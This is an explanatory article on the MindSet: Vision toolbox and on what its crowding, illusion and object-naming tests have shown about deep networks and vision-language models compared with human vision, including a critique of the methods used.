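MindSet: Vision also uses the decoder method to test crowding. In the human experiment, people see a vernier, which is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. They say whether the upper line is to the left or right of the lower one. The experimenter finds the offset at which they are correct 75 percent of the time, and a smaller offset means better performance. Drawing a square around the lines makes the task much harder, an effect called crowding. Adding more squares in a row on both sides makes it easier again, which is called uncrowding. The usual explanation, from Gestalt psychology, is that the squares form a group and the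 visual system processes the lines separately from it.

Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019) explain in *Beyond Bouma's window* why uncrowding is a problem for many theories. Adding squares as far as 8.5 degrees of visual angle from the target improved people's judgements of offsets smaller than 200 seconds of arc, less than a hundredth of that distance. For decades, researchers had thought that objects interfere with a target only if they are within about half the target's distance from the point of gaze. Models based on this idea blend the target with whatever is near it, so adding another square can't help. The team ran many models on up to 40 arrangements and found that a component for grouping elements greatly improved performance.

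MindSet adapts the stimuli from this line of research. The surrounding shapes are squares, circles, hexagons, octagons, stars and diamonds, arranged in up to three rows and seven columns. A readout is trained to classify the direction of the lines' offset in images where the lines and shapes are apart, then tested on images where the lines are inside a shape. In a human-like network, accuracy should fall when a single shape surrounds the lines and recover when that shape is part of a suitable row.

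A fall followed by a recovery is a hard pattern for a model to match. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of readout affects a model's scores, but they point out that a readout that only rescales the model's output and keeps its order can't turn a steady decline into a decline and a recovery. A bias in one direction, like the one the Ebbinghaus test is meant to detect, could more easily arise by accident.

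Freezing the network greatly affects the result. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested AlexNet on displays of 256 small striped patches. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches lined up to form a contour. With the network frozen after ordinary ImageNet training, a readout detected the contour with at most 68 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the team trained the network itself on the task, accuracy reached 94.3 percent. Similarly, networks trained only on ImageNet showed no uncrowding, but showed a human-like effect after further training.

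The 2026 toolbox paper still states that standard DNNs can't explain uncrowding. After this result, that holds for networks trained in the usual way, but not for every network that could be trained with the same architecture. MindSet keeps its networks frozen, so it tests what ordinary training has already produced. This is the right test for the claim that object recognition alone leads to human-like vision. A modeller who adds training on the task must defend a different claim, because people show uncrowding without that training. Doshi and colleagues say they aren't proposing that people learn to detect contours through explicit training of this kind.

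### Out-of-distribution classification

The third method tests a network trained to name objects in photographs on pictures of the same kinds of object in an unfamiliar style. It needs no readout, and the score is the share of pictures the network names correctly. In the 2026 tests, Biscione and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses.

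Many of these pictures are based on 36 line drawings, each of a different ImageNet category. One script replaces the lines with dots. Another removes the outline and fills the object's interior with copies of a single letter, digit or punctuation mark, at a random size and angle, so an aeroplane becomes a region of tilted letters on a plain background. People still recognise it because they group similar marks into a surface and see the edge of that surface as the object's outline. In the dotted drawings, they join the dots into continuous lines. Neither version contains the textures of metal and sky that a network might use to identify an aeroplane.

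The method depends on the network not having seen the style of image before. People can recognize line drawings without practice. In a 1962 study, a child who had never been shown any could readily identify them. But some recent networks learned from enormous collections of web images, and Biscione and colleagues ask how many of those were line drawings. If such a network succeeds, it may be because it had practice with drawings. Failure is more informative, since any practice should have helped.

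### When a human-like network should do worse

In some of MindSet's tests, a network should do worse when an image is distorted, because the distortion impairs people too. Engineers, by contrast, usually want a network to cope with every distortion.

One set hides simple geometric shapes among other lines. Each shape appears in four settings, with more of its edges continuing into the surrounding lines in each successive setting. The more lines continue, the harder people find it to pick out the shape. The suggested test is to train a readout on the plain shapes and apply it to the hidden ones. The result is human-like if accuracy drops further as more lines continue. A drop alone would prove little, since clutter could confuse almost any classifier.

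The "Frankenstein" silhouettes come from Baker and Elder's study of object parts. They cut a silhouette, such as a bear's, into an upper and a lower half and flipped the upper half from left to right. In the fragmented version, the two halves no longer fit together. In the Frankenstein version, they slid the upper half sideways until the outlines met, making a single object again. This keeps almost every small stretch of contour but makes the overall shape wrong. People did much worse with both versions than with intact silhouettes. The networks Baker and Elder tested did about as well with the Frankenstein version as with the intact one, which suggests the networks relied on local contours.

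The networks' steady accuracy would be a strength on a leaderboard, but it counts against them as models of human vision. The comparison needs a network that recognises intact silhouettes well, because the accuracy of one that recognises hardly any can't fall much.

### Settings, files and intended uses

Researchers can use the pictures as they are or generate new ones with scripts. Each script reads a plain-text configuration file that sets the image size, background colour, number of pictures and experiment-specific details, such as the spacing of the dots in dotted drawings. Most ready-made sets have about 5,000 pictures per condition. Some are far smaller because they recreate a fixed set of original stimuli. For example, one set of line figures has 26 items in each of three conditions.

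Every set comes with an annotation file, a table that lists each picture and the values used to draw it. In the Ebbinghaus set, for example, a researcher can have the readout estimate the size of the surrounding circles instead of the central one by naming a different column of the table, "NormSizeFlankers". The table also allows stricter tests. The Müller-Lyer illusion should grow as the angle of the arrowheads becomes sharper, and because the set varies that angle, a researcher can check whether a network's errors grow in the same way.

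Changing the settings can also spoil an experiment. If a user fills both the object and the background of a textured drawing with characters, people may struggle to recognise the object too, and a network's failure would then no longer show that it differs from people. Biscione and colleagues ask anyone who changes the illusions to check that the new versions still work on people.

The code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The images are on the data-sharing site Kaggle under an open Creative Commons licence, in full and "lite" versions.

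The three methods are suggestions. In 2023 the team promised to add better tests if other researchers found them. The later papers propose further uses, such as disabling parts of a network to see which ones an effect depends on, or training it on objects in one position and testing it on others. Researchers can also ask a vision language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, what is in a picture. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) built 22 of the tests in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* from MindSet in this way. The answers are informative about vision only if the model's words reliably reflect how it processes the image.

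MindSet's stimuli are all still pictures, so researchers can't use them to study motion perception or effects that depend on one image following another.

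## What the tests have shown, and who has used them

Most of the results so far come from Biscione and colleagues, who tested 15 networks for the March 2026 version of their paper. Outside the group, two researchers in New Zealand have used the toolbox to examine commercial AI models.

### Fifteen networks and nine experiments

Seven of the 15 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image: two ResNets, two ResNeXts and three ConvNeXts. Six are transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn which patches to combine: three ViTs and three DeiTs. The other two are FocalNets, which gather information from around each patch, in less detail farther away. They were the only networks without Brain-Scores, but the team liked their resemblance to the eye, which also sees most sharply at the centre. Two of the ConvNeXts topped Brain-Score's neural and behavioural rankings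 when the team wrote the paper.

The models also differed in their training. The ResNets were trained only on ImageNet. The ResNeXts were first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and some of the ConvNeXts and ViTs were first trained on LAION, a vast collection of captioned web images.

The main results cover nine experiments. Three compare activations, three use readouts to look for illusions, and three test whether the networks can name objects drawn in unfamiliar styles. For the first six, the main text reports results for only one layer per network, the one with the largest difference between conditions. The team says readers will know this approach from Brain-Score, which also scores a network by its best layer. An appendix shows every layer, and several of the human-like results look much weaker there.

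| Experiment | Human-like result | Layer with the largest effect | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodal completion | A half-hidden shape is closer to the whole shape than a notched one is | Yes, but small | Tiny differences that vary from layer to layer |
| Non-accidental properties | Straightening a curve changes an object more than bending it further | Yes, but small | The two changes have much the same effect |
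| Relations between parts | Moving one part past its neighbour changes an object more than moving both together | No | Much the same effect, with some layers leaning the wrong way |
| Jastrow illusion | The lower of two equal arcs looks larger | Yes in most networks, though some estimates are ten times the true size | No systematic effect |
| Ebbinghaus illusion | A circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones | Mixed | The clearest difference is in the wrong direction |
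| Müller-Lyer illusion | A line looks longer with outward fins than with inward ones | Not in most networks | Human-like in some layers of a few transformers |

### One layer or all of them

In the amodal completion test, one ResNeXt showed the largest difference in its early layers, which would fit the early timing of the effect in people, but the difference vanished in later layers. One DeiT kept a very small difference through most of its depth. Biscione and colleagues write in the appendix that picking the layer with the largest effect is "uninformative", which undercuts the way they present their main results. The results from the full set of layers are better evidence, and they give little reason to think the networks have either amodal completion or a human-like sensitivity to non-accidental properties.

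The same rule can hide a success. In the middle layers of the largest DeiT, the readouts overestimated lines with outward fins and underestimated lines with inward ones, as people do, and the estimates were reasonable in size. In the final layer, the estimates were far too low for both kinds of line. The main text's claim that networks "consistently failed" to show the Müller-Lyer illusion is too strong, although a few matching layers could be a coincidence.

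Significance tests don't help to decide which differences matter. The team ran them at every layer, treating the pictures as if they were participants, and nearly all the results were highly significant, including some in the wrong direction. With thousands of pictures, this is hard to avoid. For two conditions with n pictures each, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n/2)

where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each condition. Suppose the average similarities are 0.981 and 0.980 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so that d is 0.1. With 5,000 pictures per condition, t is 5. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme less than once in a million tests, yet the similarities differ by only a thousandth. The effect size d can mislead as well, because a network's responses usually vary much less than those of human participants. If the standard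 deviation were 0.001, the same difference would give a d of 1, which psychologists would call a large effect.

The most promising results from the similarity method come from an experiment in the appendix on how the visual system divides objects into parts. The original picture shows two shapes that touch at one point. One altered version moves the shapes apart, and the other cuts through one of them. People find the first version more like the original because both parts are still whole, and many of the networks showed the same pattern. In the largest ConvNeXt, the first version's cosine similarity to the original was higher than the second's by an average of 0.212 for unfamiliar blobs and 0.125 for familiar shapes such as circles and triangles.

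Georgin Jacob and colleagues reported in 2021 that VGG-16, an older network, failed a similar test, but that failure evidently doesn't apply to networks in general. People, though, prefer the natural split whether or not they know the shapes, while the networks' preference is much weaker for familiar ones. The MindSet team can't explain why, and wants more experiments before anyone concludes that networks divide objects as people do.

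The team considers its depth drawings the most problematic of the similarity tests. People easily pick out a solid-looking line drawing among copies facing another way, but have more trouble when the drawings contain only flat-looking parts of the same figure. In a human-like network, the solid-looking drawings should therefore be the least similar to their turned copies. The conditions overlapped in some networks, and the ResNeXts mostly showed the reverse of the human pattern. The team takes this as a sign that the networks don't encode three-dimensional shape. In one figure caption, however, the team gives the opposite prediction, so the reversed result needs checking against the public raw data. The overlap in the other networks doesn't fit the human pattern under either prediction.

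The networks' clearest failures are in naming objects, a test that needs neither a readout nor a choice of layer. People name well over 90 percent of the pictures correctly. The networks did best on plain line drawings and silhouettes, but still did much worse than people. The gap was wider for dotted drawings and for objects filled with characters or short lines. Some of the networks may have been trained on line drawings from LAION, and they still did worse than people.

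### What the illusion failures show

After training on scattered shapes, many of the readouts couldn't measure size at all when the shapes were arranged to form the illusion. Some of their errors were below −100 percent, which means the estimated sizes were negative. Such a readout might miss an illusion that the network is subject to. Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that their readouts may have been too simple or not trained enough.

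The training was brief. Each readout went through its pictures 20 times in batches of 100, which makes 1,000 updates for a set of 5,000 pictures. The learning rate was 0.00001, and Adam, the training rule the team used, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update. A weight could therefore move by only about 0.01 in total. That might be enough for a readout with many thousands of inputs, because the small changes add up, but not for one with a few hundred.

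A more powerful readout would bring a different problem, because researchers would have to work out whether an illusion it reproduced came from the network or from the readout itself. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* that the retina already contains all the information needed for any visual task. A clever enough readout could therefore succeed with the retina alone, but that wouldn't make the retina a good model of the rest of the visual system.

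The 2026 results don't establish that the networks lack human-like size illusions, because there was no check that a small readout can measure size in the arrangement used for the illusion. MindSet already has suitable pictures for checking this with the Jastrow illusion, in which the arcs are stacked as usual but differ in size. If a readout can tell which of those arcs is larger, and then gives equal arcs equal sizes, the network probably isn't subject to the illusion. If the readout can't tell which is larger, its answers about the equal arcs aren't evidence either way.

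### Testing vision language models like patients

Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs have made the main independent use of the toolbox. They gave three vision-language models the kind of tests a neurologist might give a stroke patient, and released a preprint in April 2025. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the article has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

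Between August and November 2024, Tangtartharakul and Storrs ran 51 tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 were built from MindSet. Depending on the test, the model had to name an object, judge whether two things were the same, choose the picture most like a target, or answer yes or no. They sent each question as a separate request so that earlier pictures couldn't influence the answer. The MindSet team had seen this problem in informal trials with GPT-4, which sometimes called a textured aeroplane a banana after seeing a banana's silhouette.

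Because MindSet has no human data, the two researchers recruited 60 people online to take its tests and a few of the clinical ones, and used published norms for the rest. They counted a deficit as clinically significant if a model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average. On the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had 18 deficits and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 16. The count is a poor guide to how large the deficits were. If people average 98 percent on an easy test with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model that scores 94 percent has a clinically significant deficit.

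The models were slightly better than people at recognising objects, but much worse at low-level tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines, and at mid-level ones, such as matching abstract shapes. On a scale where 0 means equal to people, they averaged 0.39 lower on low-level tests than on high-level ones, and 0.32 lower on mid-level tests. The three models had much the same strengths and weaknesses. In the University of Auckland statement, Storrs says this combination of strengths and weaknesses would be extremely rare in a person, since people who have trouble with simple shapes usually have trouble recognising objects too. She suggests that the models' training data contain plenty of object names but few descriptions of the exact size, shape and position of lines.

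In most of the high-level tests the models had to name something, while in most of the others they had to make a comparison, so they might simply be better at naming than at comparing. However, in one pair of clinical tests, the models named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but were considerably less accurate when the same letters and shapes overlapped. Both tests involved naming, so at least part of the difficulty seems to come from the picture.

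An especially striking result came from the test of amodal completion, in which models had to choose which of two shapes, one whole and one notched, was more like a half-hidden target. All three models chose the notched shape, the wrong answer by human standards, more often than chance. They seem to have matched the target's visible outline and ignored what the shape in front might be hiding. Other MindSet results are less secure, such as those on relations between parts, where the test had only about five trials. The study did not include the illusions, crowding or the dot patterns.

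Tangtartharakul and Storrs also found that some of the toolbox's filled-in pictures were missing part of the object. For example, the texture covered the head of a hammer but not its handle. They dropped the hammer, teapot, toucan and penguin from those sets, which left 32 of the 36 categories. The MindSet team's own tests of 15 networks also used 32 categories, but the team doesn't say whether it dropped the same four.

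Newer models have had trouble with similar tasks in studies that didn't use MindSet. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed simple tests of comparing two images, jumping from one part of an image to another, or following a contour. On BabyVision, a set of basic visual tasks, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 49.7 percent and human adults scored 94.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Later models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do at the end of 2026.

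Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model sees as people do. Biscione and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o named textured objects better than GPT-4, which had called a textured banana a pair of scissors. They couldn't tell whether the newer model's vision was more human-like or it had just been trained on more images of that kind.

### Brain-Score and parallel test sets

Three experiments in MindSet are now also in Brain-Score, in the datasets Baker2022 and BMD2024. Baker2022 comes from the study of fragmented and "Frankenstein" silhouettes that DiCarlo's team had promised to add. The MindSet team cites Brain-Score's human results on BMD2024 for its figure of over 90 percent.

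This addition gives the experiments a wider audience and supplies some of the human data that the toolbox lacks. It also puts them on a leaderboard, which MindSet's makers had refused to build, and the average score can hide a failure on any one experiment. The addition isn't strong evidence that modellers are using the toolbox, because Baker and Elder published their experiment before MindSet existed.

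Two and a half years after the toolbox's first release, few researchers outside Bowers's group appear to have published work that uses it. Several teams share its aims but have built their own tests. The closest to Bowers's group is the Valencia team behind the "Turing test", Vila-Tomás and colleagues. Their tests cover ten properties of early vision, such as how well people see patterns of different fineness and colour, and how a textured background masks a pattern in front of it. They first presented the idea at Bristol in 2022, and are now working with Bowers to extend the set to 20 properties as a complement to his tests. This would fill the gap left when MindSet's planned test of contrast sensitivity was dropped. It would also supply human reference curves, which the Valencia team already has for about 70 percent of its tests.

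In the Valencia team's demonstration, a model based on classic vision research behaved more like people than two networks that were freer to learn their own settings. This was to be expected, since the model and the tests draw on the same research. The team got a more useful result by adjusting a parameter that controlled the model's overly sharp response to colour. The response became more human-like, so the test had helped the team find a specific repair. Rafal Mantiuk's laboratory has done similar work on a larger scale, comparing 45 models with human data on low-level vision.

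The York University study of illusions is also separate from MindSet. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes the experiment, in which people and macaques watched steady motion and then looked at a stationary object. People saw the object displaced in the opposite direction, and the position signals in the monkeys' IT neurons shifted the same way. Standard vision networks showed no shift. Most such networks would need some form of memory to show the illusion, because they process each picture separately and keep no trace of earlier motion. Kohitij Kar, the study's senior author, also co-wrote the original Brain-Score paper, so researchers on both sides of the dispute now use illusions to look for flaws in networks.
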